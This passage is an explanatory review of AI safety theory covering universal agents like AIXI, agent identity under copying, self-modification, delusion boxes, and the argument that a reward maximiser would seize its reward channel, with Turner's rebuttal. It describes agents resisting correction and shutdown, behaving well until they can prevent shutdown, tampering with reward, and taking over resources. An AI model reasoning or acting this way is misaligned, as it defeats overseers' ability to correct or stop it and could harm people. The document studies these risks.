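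More experience makes this worse. Martin and colleagues proved a general version. Their proof uses the environments, among those AIXI considers, in which the probabilities of the possible next percepts add up to less than 1. They interpret the shortfall as the probability of death. For each environment with a risk of death, there is another without it, in which the same probabilities are scaled up to add up to 1.

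If an agent has a 0.1 probability of dying at every step in an environment, that environment gives each percept the agent survives to receive only 0.9 times the probability that an otherwise identical safe environment gives it. After the agent survives 50 steps, the risky environment's weight relative to the safe one has fallen to 0.9⁵⁰, or about 1/194, of its starting value, even though the probability of dying at the next step is still 0.1. Only the agent's death could count in favour of the risky environment, and the agent cannot learn from its own death. Martin and colleagues also show that the probability AIXI gives to dying on the course it actually follows tends to zero, whatever the true risk.

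A lone agent has about a half-percent chance of surviving 50 such steps, so it is reasonable to treat its survival as some evidence of safety. In Orseau's scenario, one program is certain to have an unbroken record of rewards however many times the environment copies and deletes, so that record is no evidence against copying.

AIXI can still expect to die in other ways. In one of Martin and colleagues' examples, one action is always safe and the other is a jump off a cliff. AIXI never jumps, and on the safe path the deadly environment and its safe twin make the same predictions, so AIXI never becomes more confident that jumping is harmless. Its overconfidence is therefore about risks it has already taken and survived. Orseau gave another example in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013). Because its sensors and effectors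 belong to the environment, an agent in the traditional framework can predict that an anvil will destroy its robot body and that it will then receive no more information or reward.

### How a habit becomes an identity

The learning versions of the copy-centred and slot-centred agents have a rule for valuing copies, but, like AIXI, they observe nothing that reveals that copies exist. Orseau therefore expects them to behave much like AIXI if they consider every computable environment, though he does not prove this.

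He limits these agents to environments that are versions of the copy-then-delete offer, so that they know about the copies. The agents then know both rewards and that accepting produces one doomed copy and one survivor, but they do not know where the copies go. In some versions the survivor moves to another slot, and in others it keeps its old slot and the doomed copy goes elsewhere. Even a program that chooses action 0 may end up in a different slot.

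With this restriction, the learning copy-centred agent behaves exactly like the one that knows its environment, with the same threshold of 11R′ at γ = 0.9, because it only has the slot numbers left to learn, and they don't affect its value function.

Only the slot numbers matter to a slot-centred agent, but it never observes them. Orseau's last proposition concerns the static agent for slot 1 when copying and staying give the same reward. Orseau proved that if the agent is forced for long enough, starting from the first step, to follow a fixed computable policy such as accepting the copy every time, it will keep following that policy forever after the forcing stops.

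The static agent's formula counts a reward only if the agent has always been in slot 1, so when it plans, it considers only environments in which its past actions have kept it there. After a long run of acceptances, nearly all the remaining weight belongs to environments in which accepting will always keep the survivor in slot 1. One of these environments sends the agent to slot 2, where no reward counts, as soon as it departs from its routine. The agent's experience has not ruled out this environment because the agent has never departed from its routine.

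Some invented weights show how the proof works. Suppose both rewards are 1 and γ is 0.9, so an endless stream of reward is worth 10. The environments in which the habit always keeps the agent in slot 1 have a total weight of 0.6, including 0.02 for the one that punishes any departure. The weight of the environments in which the habit will eventually fail has shrunk to 0.01. Continuing is then worth at least 0.6 × 10 = 6, and departing is worth less than (0.6 − 0.02 + 0.01) × 10 = 5.9, so the agent continues.

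Likewise, if the agent had always been forced to stay, it would keep staying. In Orseau's actual environment, each copy moves the survivor to the next slot, so after 1,000 forced copies the agent is in slot 1,001 but still plans as if it had never left slot 1. A static agent that knew the environment would have turned down the first copy.

The proposition covers only equal rewards, so it does not show that a habit could withstand a better offer. The time needed to establish the habit also depends on the weight of the environment that punishes departures from it. A program for that environment must contain a description of the habit, so a more complicated habit lowers the environment's weight and should require longer forcing.

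Orseau presented a human version of this problem in his talk. A person goes to sleep in a grey room, and an automated process duplicates him during the night. The left copy wakes up in a blue room and gets $100,000. The right copy wakes up in a red room and is painlessly killed. By the copy-centred agent's reasoning, a person who values the rest of his life at L dollars should compare L with ½ × ($100,000 + L), and accept the duplication only if L is less than $100,000.

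Orseau then supposes that somebody has forced the person through this procedure on 1,000 nights without payment, and that he has woken up in the blue room every morning. Each of the thousand copies that died in the red room had also woken up only in the blue room until then. The night before, each could have concluded that it was the one who always wakes up there, just as he is tempted to conclude now.

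The organisers announce that the following night the left copy will go to the red room and the right copy to the blue one. A person who now thinks of himself as the left copy has a reason to refuse, much as the slot-centred agent avoids departing from its routine. The swap makes no difference on the copy-centred accounting, because one copy will still wake up in each room.

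## Proofs about agents that can rewrite or replace themselves

Orseau's agents can be copied or deleted, but their programs never change, so he did not have to decide how an agent should value a successor that behaves differently. Suppose the program in body A earns 1 point at every step, and a technician offers to replace it with one that would earn 2. With γ at 0.9, the present program's endless stream of reward is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 points and the replacement's is worth 20. An agent that counts all the reward reaching body A therefore accepts. A slot-centred agent counts reward at body A only while its own program runs there, so it values replacement at 0 and refuses. The copy-centred agent also refuses, because the new program is not a copy of it.

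The choices reverse when the agents receive penalties. If the present program loses 1 point per step and the replacement would lose 2, the agent that counts everything reaching the body keeps the present program. The slot-centred agent lets the technician replace the program, just as it would leave a slot that brought only penalties.

Theorists of self-modification have mostly studied agents of the first kind, which keep counting utility after their program changes. They ask which changes such an agent would make to itself.

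### An offer to become a simpleton

*Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011) describes AIXI-like agents that can modify their own code, in an environment that has read-only access to that code. The environment can therefore reward an agent for its code as well as its actions.

This makes possible an offer called the Simpleton Gambit. In the human version, published in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2011, edited by Schmidhuber, Thórisson and Looks), a famous scientist whom you trust completely offers you an operation. It will make you happy, all-knowing or immortal forever, whichever you choose, but it will leave you as intelligent as a stone. The operation also has a small chance of going wrong.

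For a theoretical agent, the operation installs a program that always takes the same action, and the environment then gives the maximum reward at every step. Suppose the maximum is 1 and the agent currently receives 0.7 per step. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, refusing is worth 7 and accepting is worth 10, so the agent accepts. Intelligence has value in the formula only as a means of getting reward, and after the operation the agent can get the maximum reward without it.

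AlexMennen's *Simpleton Gambit*, an article on the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, gives the same general answer. A utility maximiser accepts the gambit, but does very badly if it has mistaken some other situation for it, because it can no longer do anything about the mistake. If a false offer leaves the simpleton with nothing, the agent in the example should accept only if it thinks the offer is more than 70% likely to be genuine.

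Orseau and Ring considered four kinds of agent, which choose actions by the same formula but count different things as utility. The reinforcement-learning agent counts reward, the goal-seeking agent counts reaching a fixed goal, preferably soon, and the knowledge-seeking agent counts how many candidate environments it has ruled out. Under these definitions, each of these three agents has reason to accept an offer that gives it more of what it counts as utility than it could get by staying intelligent.

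The fourth agent, which counts correct predictions of its next observation, is harder to tempt. Ring and Orseau note in the companion paper that the number of errors a universal predictor makes is roughly the negative logarithm of the weight it first gave to the true environment. If that weight was 2^(−1000), the agent makes about 1,000 errors however long it runs, so a promise of perfect prediction would add little. The companion paper also defines a survival agent, whose utility is 1 while its original code is intact and 0 otherwise. No offer could persuade this agent to accept the operation, because destroying its original code would reduce its utility to 0.

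### Three ways to value a change to oneself

In their 2016 paper on self-modification, Everitt and colleagues showed that whether an agent would change its own goal without being rewarded for it depends on two details of how the agent calculates value.

In their model, each action has two parts. One part affects the world, and the other selects the policy that will choose the next action. An agent that selects its current policy again has not modified itself. In a second version, the agent selects its next utility function, and its next policy is the best one according to that function. A utility function here gives each history a number between 0 and 1, and in reinforcement learning that number is the latest reward.

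Ordinary learning does not count as self-modification in this model. A standard learning algorithm changes which action it takes in a given situation, but the rule that determines its next action from its whole history stays fixed. Rewriting the learning algorithm would change that rule, so it would count as self-modification.

The three value functions are as follows, where h′ is the history after the next action and percept, and E means the average over possible percepts:

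Hedonistic: E[u_new(h′) + γ · V(h′)]

Ignorant: E[u_now(h′) + γ · V(h′, if the present policy continues)]

Realistic: E[u_now(h′) + γ · V(h′, if the newly selected policy takes over)]

The hedonistic agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have then. The other two judge the whole future by their current utility function (u_now), but only the realistic agent takes into account that a modified program will act differently.

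Suppose the warehouse robot's utility function gives it 0.5 for every step in which it shelves a parcel, which it can do at every step. It discovers a command that makes the function return 1 whatever happens. Afterwards every action would seem equally good to the program, and suppose that it would park in a corner. The robot can still shelve one parcel during the step in which it gives the command. At γ = 0.9, the values are:

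| Agent | Leave the function alone | Give the command | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Gives the command |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Either |
| Realistic | 5 | 0.5 | Leaves it alone |

The theorem about hedonistic agents generalises the first row. No utility can exceed 1, so no policy can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ). A policy that always sets the utility function to 1 reaches that limit, so it is optimal after every history, whatever it does to the world. Everitt and colleagues consider this the most dangerous of the failures, because the agent might afterwards care only about surviving to enjoy its utility and be hard to stop. Alternatively, it might not care whether anyone shuts it down, and they leave open what determines which of these happens.

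For the ignorant agent, they proved that two policies have the same value if they differ only in which modification they make at one step. The agent calculates value as if its present policy will keep choosing the actions, so the modification doesn't change the result. Its main risk is modifying itself by accident. In one of their examples, a Mars rover runs into a rock and damages its own computer, which the model treats as selecting a worse policy. Agents whose designers assumed that actions can never affect the agent itself are typically ignorant in this sense.

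The realistic agent is the safe one. If its first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts will also choose optimal actions, as judged by the original utility function. To prove this, suppose the agent's current policy is optimal and the agent could replace it with one that would choose a suboptimal action after some percept. The model gives every percept a positive probability, so the replacement would lower expected utility, if only slightly. An agent following an optimal policy therefore never makes that replacement. Any policy it does install acts optimally at the next step, and the same argument applies there.

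Bill Hibbard had already proved in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that an agent will not modify itself if it requires a strict gain in value before doing so. Everitt and colleagues' result does not depend on this requirement. A realistic agent can break ties in any way, because only harmless modifications can tie with doing nothing. Under Hibbard's rule, even an ignorant agent would not modify itself, but only because the rule settles all its ties in favour of no change.

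Harmless modifications can include useful ones, such as faster code that behaves the same way. The guarantee also covers only situations that the agent's own choices can lead to, so it doesn't rule out a successor that would act badly in a room it will never enter.

A realistic agent would accept the replacement that earns 2 points instead of 1, because its current utility function counts the reward whichever program earns it. The theorem does not rule this out, because it assumes that the first policy is already optimal, in which case no replacement could double its earnings under the same conditions.

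The agent protects its current utility function, which can be a problem if the designers got that function wrong. Everitt and colleagues expect the agent to resist correction. If the designers meant the function to change as the agent learned what people value, the agent would have an incentive to modify itself so that it stops learning. It may also remove any exploration its designers added, since exploration usually lowers expected utility.

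### What the safe result assumes

The realistic agent would accept the Simpleton Gambit. It would judge the future by its current utility function, which counts reward. It would correctly foresee that the simpleton will do nothing intelligent, but the environment still gives the simpleton 1 point per step, so the agent again compares 10 with 7.

This does not contradict the theorem, because Everitt and colleagues assume "modification independence", meaning that the agent's beliefs and utility functions may depend on its percepts and its past actions in the world, but not on which modifications it has made. They defend this as reasonable if the agent's internals have enough integrity that percepts cannot depend on them. The assumption fails in Orseau and Ring's framework, where the environment can read the agent's code. It would also fail in the warehouse if the wall computer checked a robot's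 software version before awarding points.

Everitt and colleagues also assume that the agent knows exactly what each modification would do, and they call relaxing this assumption an important next step. In their model, only the agent can modify itself. Their proofs also don't rule out manipulation of percepts. A realistic chess program would not rewrite its utility function, but it might still make the chessboard program report wins it had not earned, which is the kind of manipulation a delusion box allows.

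The model lets the agent modify itself in any way at any time, which is more power than a real agent would have. This strengthens the result, because an agent that refrains from modifying itself when it could change anything would also refrain when it could change less.

### Agents that reason imperfectly

The proof holds only for an exactly optimal agent, because the agent must reject any successor that carries even a tiny expected loss. An agent that can misjudge values by a small amount is not guaranteed to do this.

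Suppose a program earns 1 point per step, γ is 0.9, and its choices can be up to 0.1 points worse than the best available. All reward after the first 44 steps is worth 0.9⁴⁴ × 10, or about 0.097 points, at the start. The program might therefore install a successor that works normally for 44 steps and then stops forever. Valued at the step when it stops, the loss is the full 10 points.

If the program could not modify itself, it would choose again at every step. Each choice could still lose up to 0.1 points, but the discounted total of these losses from any step onward could never exceed 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1 point. Self-modification is worse because the program makes its mistake once and the successor cannot correct it. Discounting also makes the mistake look small until the modification has been made. The arithmetic shows only what can result from such an error. How often a real program would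 make it depends on which modifications it comes across and what kind of mistakes it makes.

One remedy is to require proof before an agent changes itself. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design, can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite will increase expected utility. *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) studies agents that also approve a modification only if they can find a proof about it.

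The successor will also act on proofs, so to approve it without checking every future action in advance, the present program has to trust the successor's method of proof, which may be the same as its own. But a consistent system of mathematics cannot in general prove that everything it proves is true. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe two ways to fail. If the program's reasoning about its successors is too powerful, the reasoning becomes inconsistent and the program may approve obviously bad modifications. If the reasoning is too weak, the program cannot approve even obviously good ones.

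*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012), which the multi-slot model followed, avoids the question by putting the reasoning in the definition of the best agent rather than requiring it of the agent. Orseau and Ring limit memory and the number of computing steps per action, and consider every self-modifying program that fits within those limits. The best agent is the program with the highest expected utility, counting the effects of its future modifications. No general method can compute which program this is, but it is an ordinary program that could run on the given machine. It may or may not reason about itself, depending on whether doing so is worth the computation.

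### When the environment can change the agent's memory

So far the agent has made all the changes. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, a second paper from 2012, Orseau and Ring let the environment rewrite the agent's record of its past, but not its code.

A deterministic agent can detect some forgeries by recalculating what it would have done at each point in its record. If a recorded action is different, the record has been changed. But Orseau and Ring prove that an environment can avoid this test indefinitely. It lets the agent act normally for, say, ten steps, then erases the last five and changes the final remaining observation. Every remaining action is still the one the agent would have chosen. After 1,000 real steps, the environment has made 100 such changes and the agent remembers only about 500 steps.

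A reliable clock would expose this trick, because the record would be too short. Orseau and Ring argue, without full proofs, that some environments could still deceive a reinforcement-learning agent or a prediction-seeking agent any number of times. These agents eventually behave predictably, so an environment can write a false history containing the right actions. They expect that the knowledge-seeking agent could be deceived only a finite number of times, because its actions remain unpredictable.

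Memory changes can also make random behaviour better than any fixed rule. Orseau and Ring construct an environment that resets the agent to the same memory after each unrewarded step. It pays 1 point whenever the agent's action differs from the one it took at the second step. A deterministic agent always does the same thing with the same memory, so it never earns anything. An agent that chooses at random between two actions earns half a point per step on average. (The paper gives the average as one divided by the number of actions, which is correct only for two. With ten actions the random agent would earn 0.9, which makes the theorem's conclusion stronger.)

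An agent that knows its memory may be false does not know how many steps have passed. It needs to estimate which environments could have produced its current memory, and at which step, much as an agent in the multi-slot model needs to estimate which slot it is in. Orseau and Ring propose giving earlier steps more weight. If the weights shrink by a factor of 0.9 per step, a memory has probability 1 in an environment that always produces it and about 0.012 in one that produces it only at step 20. Orseau and Ring suspect there may be no uniquely correct way to set these weights.

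Reward also becomes less reliable. In their formula for such agents, utility depends on the agent's latest memory state, which the environment writes. The agent can influence that state only by influencing the environment.

### When the environment runs the agent

*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* removes the remaining boundary in two stages. In the first, the environment stores the agent's code and memory, while a separate, infinitely fast computer runs the code. At each step the agent proposes its next program, and the environment installs the proposal, a modified version of it, or something else.

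Such an agent can predict that people will update its software, since those people are part of the environment it models. In the warehouse, it can plan for the technician's replacement program or try to stop the technician from installing it. Orseau and Ring point out that AIXI and the Gödel machine cannot predict such updates even in principle.

In the second stage the environment also runs the code, so the agent has only as much computing power as its surroundings provide. The value of an initial program then satisfies

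V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) · [γₜ · u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)], summed over all possible πₜ

Here π₁ is the program the designers install, and πₜ is whatever the agent's part of the environment contains at step t. The distribution ρ gives the probability of each possible content, given what came before, and γₜ is the weight of step t. The best agent is the π₁ with the highest value among programs up to a chosen length.

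The formula contains no actions, observations or reward signal. The environment's laws determine everything after the first step, and Orseau and Ring write that only the process that selects the initial program exercises genuine choice. The only counterpart to "the agent's reward" is u, the function the designers use to score the contents of some region. The program need not contain u or receive any signal from it.

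Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The designers fill a small square with an initial pattern. The utility is 1 while one part of the pattern, the "heart", keeps its shape, and 0 afterwards. Moving patterns from outside can destroy the heart, so a good initial pattern must avoid them or defend itself. The agent may drift away from its original cells, and its boundary with the rest of the grid may disappear.

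The designers could equally well score only the original cells, which would resemble a slot-centred objective, or score the heart wherever it goes, which is closer to the contentist view. Orseau and Ring mention a third option, in which utility is the number of live cells in the whole grid, whether or not the agent survives. They leave open whether the initial program, the utility function or the environment's probabilities define the agent's identity. The replacement example has the same ambiguity. If u counts all points reaching body A, installing the better program is worth 20. If u counts points only while some part of the original program survives, installing the better program can be worth nothing.

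Putting the agent's code inside the environment also weakens the claim that any agent is best. For every reinforcement-learning agent, there is an environment that checks the code and always gives a reward of 0 to that agent and 1 to any other. No agent can therefore do as well as every other agent in all environments, even in the long run. AIXI avoids this problem in its usual setting because the environment receives only its actions.

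### Death and the zero point of reward

An agent can die if the environment can overwrite its code. In Martin and colleagues' model, death has a reward of zero, so shifting all the other rewards by a constant can switch an agent from seeking death to avoiding it.

Suppose that an agent receives −0.2 points for each step it stays alive. At γ = 0.9, staying alive forever is worth −2 and death is worth 0, so the agent chooses to die. If the designers add 1 to every reward, staying alive is worth 8 and the agent avoids death. The added constant raises the value of any course that continues forever by 10 but leaves the value of immediate death at 0. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number doesn't change the agent's choice, because death is still worth 0 and every other value keeps its sign.

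The effect does not require negative rewards. Suppose a safe job gives 1 point per step, and a dangerous one gives 1.5 points but carries a 5% chance of death after each step. The dangerous job is worth 1.5/(1 − 0.9 × 0.95), or about 10.3 points, and the safe one is worth 10, so the agent takes the dangerous job. After the designers add 1 to every reward, the dangerous job is worth about 17.2 points and the safe one 20. The agent now takes the safe job, although the risk and the difference in reward per step have not changed.

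A designer who treats the zero point as arbitrary can therefore accidentally change how much risk an agent accepts. The agent that counts all reward reaching its body does not have this problem when someone replaces it, provided that reward keeps arriving. Adding 1 point per step changes its comparison from 20 against 10 to 30 against 20, so the difference is still 10. The slot-centred agent is sensitive to the shift because it treats replacement as the end of its reward.

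Ring and Orseau derived self-preservation differently, using a setting where the environment can rewrite the agent and the agent can use a delusion box to give itself maximum reward. The only other program that can replace the agent is a simpleton that always receives a reward of 0. Reward is therefore highest exactly when the original code is intact, so the optimal reinforcement-learning agent behaves like the survival agent. Ring and Orseau suggest that the equivalence holds more generally, but their argument covers only this special case.

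A survival agent can also be too cautious to learn. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes the agent's program for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action, then restores it. Once the agent considers this environment likely enough, it never tries that action again, so it would never find out if the action had become safe.

### Agents that predict their own behaviour

To use the realistic value function, an agent must predict what a modified program will do. Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent already knows this, but newer universal agents learn to predict themselves. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2023) defines Self-AIXI, which predicts its own actions instead of searching through every possible plan as AIXI does.

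Self-prediction could in principle turn an ignorant agent into a realistic one. An agent that has seen its behaviour get worse after certain changes to its code can take this into account before making another. The first change is harder because, until it happens, a self-model in which the program always continues as before makes the same predictions as one in which the program stops working after a modification. The agent cannot tell from its past actions which model is right, so its decision depends on the weights it gave them at the start. AIXI has a similar difficulty predicting what would happen if it jumped off a cliff for the first time. Even if a modification only damages the program, the program may be unable to learn from the result.

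Meulemans and colleagues reject the usual assumption that an agent is separate from its environment, and they describe an embedded agent that predicts its actions and percepts together. Such an agent can represent a world in which what it sees depends on what program it is, a possibility that modification independence rules out. Better self-prediction should therefore make accidental self-modification less likely, but it gives a reward maximiser no reason to refuse the Simpleton Gambit. The agent would be more certain of what it was giving up, yet accepting would still bring more reward.

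## The argument that a reward maximiser takes over its reward channel

An agent that leaves its own program alone can still increase its reward by forging the reward signal. Several theorists have argued that a capable enough reward maximiser would do this, and would then seize control of anything that might interrupt the forgery, including people. The main objection is that training with reward does not usually produce a program whose goal is reward.

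### What four agents do with a delusion box

Ring and Orseau place a delusion box between the world and the agent's inputs. Each action consists of an ordinary action sent to the world and a short program that the box runs on whatever the world sends back. The agent observes only the program's output. At first the box passes everything through unchanged, but a warehouse robot could install a program that replaces every reward with 1, or one that shows it a full shelf.

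Ring and Orseau asked what each of their four agents would do once it had explored enough to think it probably had such a box. They offered arguments rather than full proofs.

The reward-seeking agent sets its reward to the maximum of 1 at every step. Let P be the probability it gives to having a box, and r the average reward it expects if it has one and doesn't use it. Trying to use the box is worth at least P per step. Not trying is worth at most P × r + (1 − P), which is what the agent would get if every world without a box paid the full reward. The agent therefore starts using the box, at the latest, when

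P > 1/(2 − r)

If r is 0.7, that is a probability of about 77%.

The goal-seeking agent tries the box at a much lower value of P. Its utility depends only on what it observes, and the value of reaching the goal halves with each step of delay. Suppose its goal is to see a full shelf, which would take ten steps of stacking or one step with the box. Stacking is worth 2⁻¹⁰ and using the box is worth at least P × 2⁻¹, so the agent tries the box if P exceeds 1/512.

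The prediction-seeking agent can use the box to stop making errors. In the previous section's example, the agent made about 1,000 errors while learning a true environment with a starting weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. If all the environments that contain a box start with a total weight of 2⁻²⁰, the agent makes about 20 errors before it is convinced that it has a box. It then programs the box to display a predictable sequence and never learns the rest of the environment.

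The knowledge-seeking agent behaves differently because it acts to rule out as many environments as possible. A forged observation rules out none of the environments that contain a box, since they would all display it. With the same numbers, forgery can never bring the weight of the remaining environments below 2⁻²⁰, while real observations can bring it towards 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Ring and Orseau conclude that the optimal knowledge-seeking agent, which knows its environment, will not use the box consistently, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly.

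The reward seeker can forge its reward and leave its other observations alone. The goal seeker and the predictor have to replace their observations, so they can no longer see the world. Ring and Orseau compare this behaviour to drug use, except that the reward seeker keeps its ability to reason and to see the world.

Being blind to the environment becomes dangerous if the environment can destroy the agent. A goal seeker might first look for a safe place to use the box, by hiding, removing threats or negotiating. The predictor is worse off, because watching for danger exposes it to surprises, each of which is a prediction error. The knowledge seeker also has to survive, but it gains nothing from surviving if it stops learning.

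Ring and Orseau suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. Their argument supports only the claim that such an agent would not deceive itself. The agent's utility depends on what it learns from an experiment, not on what the experiment does to anyone else.

### Two explanations of the same rewards

The delusion box works by definition, so the agent only has to discover that it has one. An agent with an ordinary reward channel also has to work out whether forged reward would count as reward.

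Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, argued that AIXI would consider the hypothesis that its reward depends on which key somebody presses on a certain computer. Because this hypothesis is true, it would probably come to dominate AIXI's beliefs. If AIXI then had any way to take over the world and control the key, it would find and use it. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) had already raised the further possibility that the agent's reward is what the computer has stored in memory rather than what the operator gives.

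*Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022), by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne, extended the argument to agents that fall short of AIXI. Cohen and Hutter explained it for general readers on the technology news site The Decoder. In their example, a magic box displays a perfectly accurate measure of how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. The designers point a camera at the display, and software reads the number and passes it to the agent as reward.

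The accurate display removes the usual explanation for reward hacking, that the designers wrote a bad rule. The number still has to travel to the agent through physical equipment, and the agent's past rewards fit two hypotheses equally well:

- Reward equals the number on the display. Cohen calls this the distal model, because the display is far from the agent's own computation.
- Reward equals the number the camera sees. He calls this the proximal model, because the camera is nearer.

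The agent can find out which model is right by putting a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. It then receives the number on the paper as its reward, which refutes the distal model. From then on, the best plan is to control the camera's input.

This is input tampering as defined in the opening section, and the agent reaches it by reasoning correctly from evidence. If the agent never ran the test and nothing ever blocked the camera, its past rewards would fit both models equally well.

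### The six assumptions

In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen went through the paper's six assumptions and discussed where most of them might fail.

| | Assumption about a very advanced agent | Where it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person could | Narrow tasks that a program can master without such reasoning |
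| 2 | It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information | Agents that someone has deliberately designed to plan differently |
| 3 | It does not start out far more confident in the distal model than in the proximal one | Chess programs and other agents with very simple worlds |
| 4 | Testing the two models costs it little | Agents that count only the next few rewards |
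| 5 | Some course of action open to it would let it take control of its reward for good | Agents whose actions cannot affect anything outside a sealed room |
| 6 | It will probably beat a less capable opponent if winning is possible | Cohen names no exception |

The first four assumptions lead to tampering, and the last two make the tampering disastrous for people. Assumption 3 is the hardest to judge. For a chess program, "I get reward when I win" is a far simpler hypothesis than one that includes planet Earth, a computer that simulates chess and a way to interfere with that computer. The program can also hardly test the second hypothesis by making chess moves. But an agent that works in the world already needs to understand computers and cameras, so the proximal model adds little complexity.

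How much confidence is too much depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose honest work earns r points per step, a successful forgery would earn 1 point per step forever, and the test costs all the reward for one step. If the agent gives the proximal model a probability of p, then the test is worthwhile when

p > r(1 − γ) / (γ(1 − r))

With r at 0.7 and γ at 0.9, the agent runs the test only if p exceeds 26%. The threshold is 2.4% at γ = 0.99, and at γ = 0.5 no probability is high enough. If the agent weighs hypotheses as AIXI does and the proximal model takes five more bits to describe than the distal one, p is about 3%, so the agent runs the test at γ = 0.99 but not at γ = 0.9. If the proximal model takes fifty more bits, the agent does not run the test even at γ = 0.999999.

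A designer might try to supply the missing confidence by covering the camera during training and pressing a button that tells the agent to ignore the resulting reward. Cohen replied that this leaves in place a slightly longer proximal model, in which reward equals what the camera sees whenever nobody is pressing the button. He thought enough complications of this kind might make the proximal model too complex for the agent to take seriously, and said he would like people to investigate this.

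### From a covered camera to a fortress

If the agent used a sheet of paper to get full reward, people would notice and switch it off. Suppose this happens after ten steps. At γ = 0.9, ten steps of full reward followed by nothing are worth 6.5 points, while honest work at 0.7 per step is worth 7. The agent should therefore keep working until it can prevent the shutdown.

For this reason, Cohen doubted that a moderately capable agent would do anything visibly wrong. His argument therefore predicts that agents that expect to be caught will behave well, so it is hard to refute by observing such agents.

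An agent that can prevent the shutdown has a reason to keep improving its defences. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, a summary of the paper, describes an agent that gets reward when its camera detects a smiling person. The agent glues a printed photograph of a smiling person to the camera, and might then eliminate anyone who could take the photograph away. Comets and cosmic rays could also damage the camera, and the agent could always use more energy to reduce those risks a little further. Cohen and Hutter conclude that the agent would compete with people for all usable energy and leave none for growing food.

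This last step relies on a very exact form of assumption 2. At γ = 0.9, reducing the chance of ever losing its reward from one in a million to one in ten million is worth at most about 0.000009 points to the agent. An exact maximiser would still use any amount of energy to do this, because its objective doesn't penalise energy use. A program that can misjudge values by 0.1 points, like the imperfect reasoners in the previous section, might ignore so small an improvement. It could still tamper with its reward and resist shutdown, since far more than 0.1 points are at stake there.

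One interviewer suggested that the agent might edit its own memory to record the maximum reward, which seems easier than taking over the world. Cohen answered that people could still shut down the computer, so the agent would also need to secure it. Once the agent is almost certain of full reward, it also has little reason to run risky experiments on itself to find out whether reward comes from the camera or from a memory cell.

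Cohen also did not expect other advanced agents to keep the first one in check. If they also maximise reward, the first agent can promise them full reward forever in return for not interfering, and they have no reason to refuse. An agent whose only task was to thwart the first would have a reason to refuse, but Cohen considered such a standoff unstable because either agent might gain an advantage and win. He accepted the interviewer's point that large groups of people have tried to take over the world and failed.

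### The objection that reward is not a goal

All six assumptions concern an agent that chooses actions to maximise whatever it believes reward to be. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher who publishes as TurnTrout, disputed that premise in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). His essay is about policy-gradient methods, which work like the learning rule in the opening section's two-button example. A network trained with these methods may have no representation of reward.

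Turner's main example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts trash in a bin. While the robot does this, its network processes information such as the position of the trash and the movement of its arm. The learning rule strengthens the computations that contributed to the rewarded action, so the robot gets better at finding trash and more inclined to pick it up. The rule would strengthen a thought such as "this will get me reward" only if the network already produced that thought and the thought helped cause the action.

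Suppose the robot later becomes intelligent enough to understand the button. It could press the button itself, but it foresees that the learning rule would then make it more inclined to press buttons and less inclined to put trash away. That outcome is bad by its current goals, so it leaves the button alone. The realistic agent in the previous section protects its utility function by the same reasoning. On Turner's account, understanding the reward channel better gives the robot more reason to avoid it.

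Turner points out that the theorems showing that some learning algorithms converge on the policy with the highest reward require the agent to try everything, so they don't settle the matter against him. If they applied to people, anyone who would find cocaine extremely rewarding would inevitably travel across the world to take it. A real robot that tried every action would soon destroy itself, so no sensible designer would make it explore that way.

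Training selects programs for high reward, but Turner argues that it selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward, so it need not favour programs that aim for reward. If the robot gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the room, then training favours reaching the goal and reaching red objects just as strongly as getting reward. He adds that evolution selected people for leaving descendants, yet most people do not make that their aim.

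Turner accepts that reward can become a goal, but he denies that it will usually be an agent's main goal. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it would reliably rather get reward without completing the task than complete the task without getting reward. He accepts that AIXI would be a reward optimiser, that some people seem to value reward for its own sake, and that trained agents may acquire a weaker interest in reward alongside their main goals.

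Even if Turner is right, the reward channel may not be safe. He quotes Quintin Pope's remark that the robot might want control of the button to stop people from changing its values. It would then take over the channel without wanting any reward from it.

### Replies to the objection

Cohen's reply in the Hear This Idea interview uses the example of an advanced agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games. In each game, the agent first has to find out what counts as success, so it must observe something, such as the score, that it treats as evidence about its goal. Cohen counts that observation as reward in the sense that matters, and the agent can interfere with it. He also thought it would take very strong evidence to show that a program could get far more reward than any person without trying to.

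The reply works for an agent that lets the score determine what it should want. But an agent might instead want to finish each level, and use the score only as evidence of whether it has. That agent would gain nothing by forging the score, just as a doctor checking whether a patient is recovering would gain nothing by holding the thermometer in iced water.

Cohen can describe this agent too. He would say it believes that reward comes from finishing levels, so firmly that it never considers the alternative. To him, saying a chess program "believes reward comes from winning" means the same as saying it "just wants to win". Much of the dispute is therefore about assumption 3. Turner expects training to produce programs with very firm goals of this sort, while Cohen expects such firmness to limit a general agent, because the agent could not adapt when its goal turned out to be wrong.

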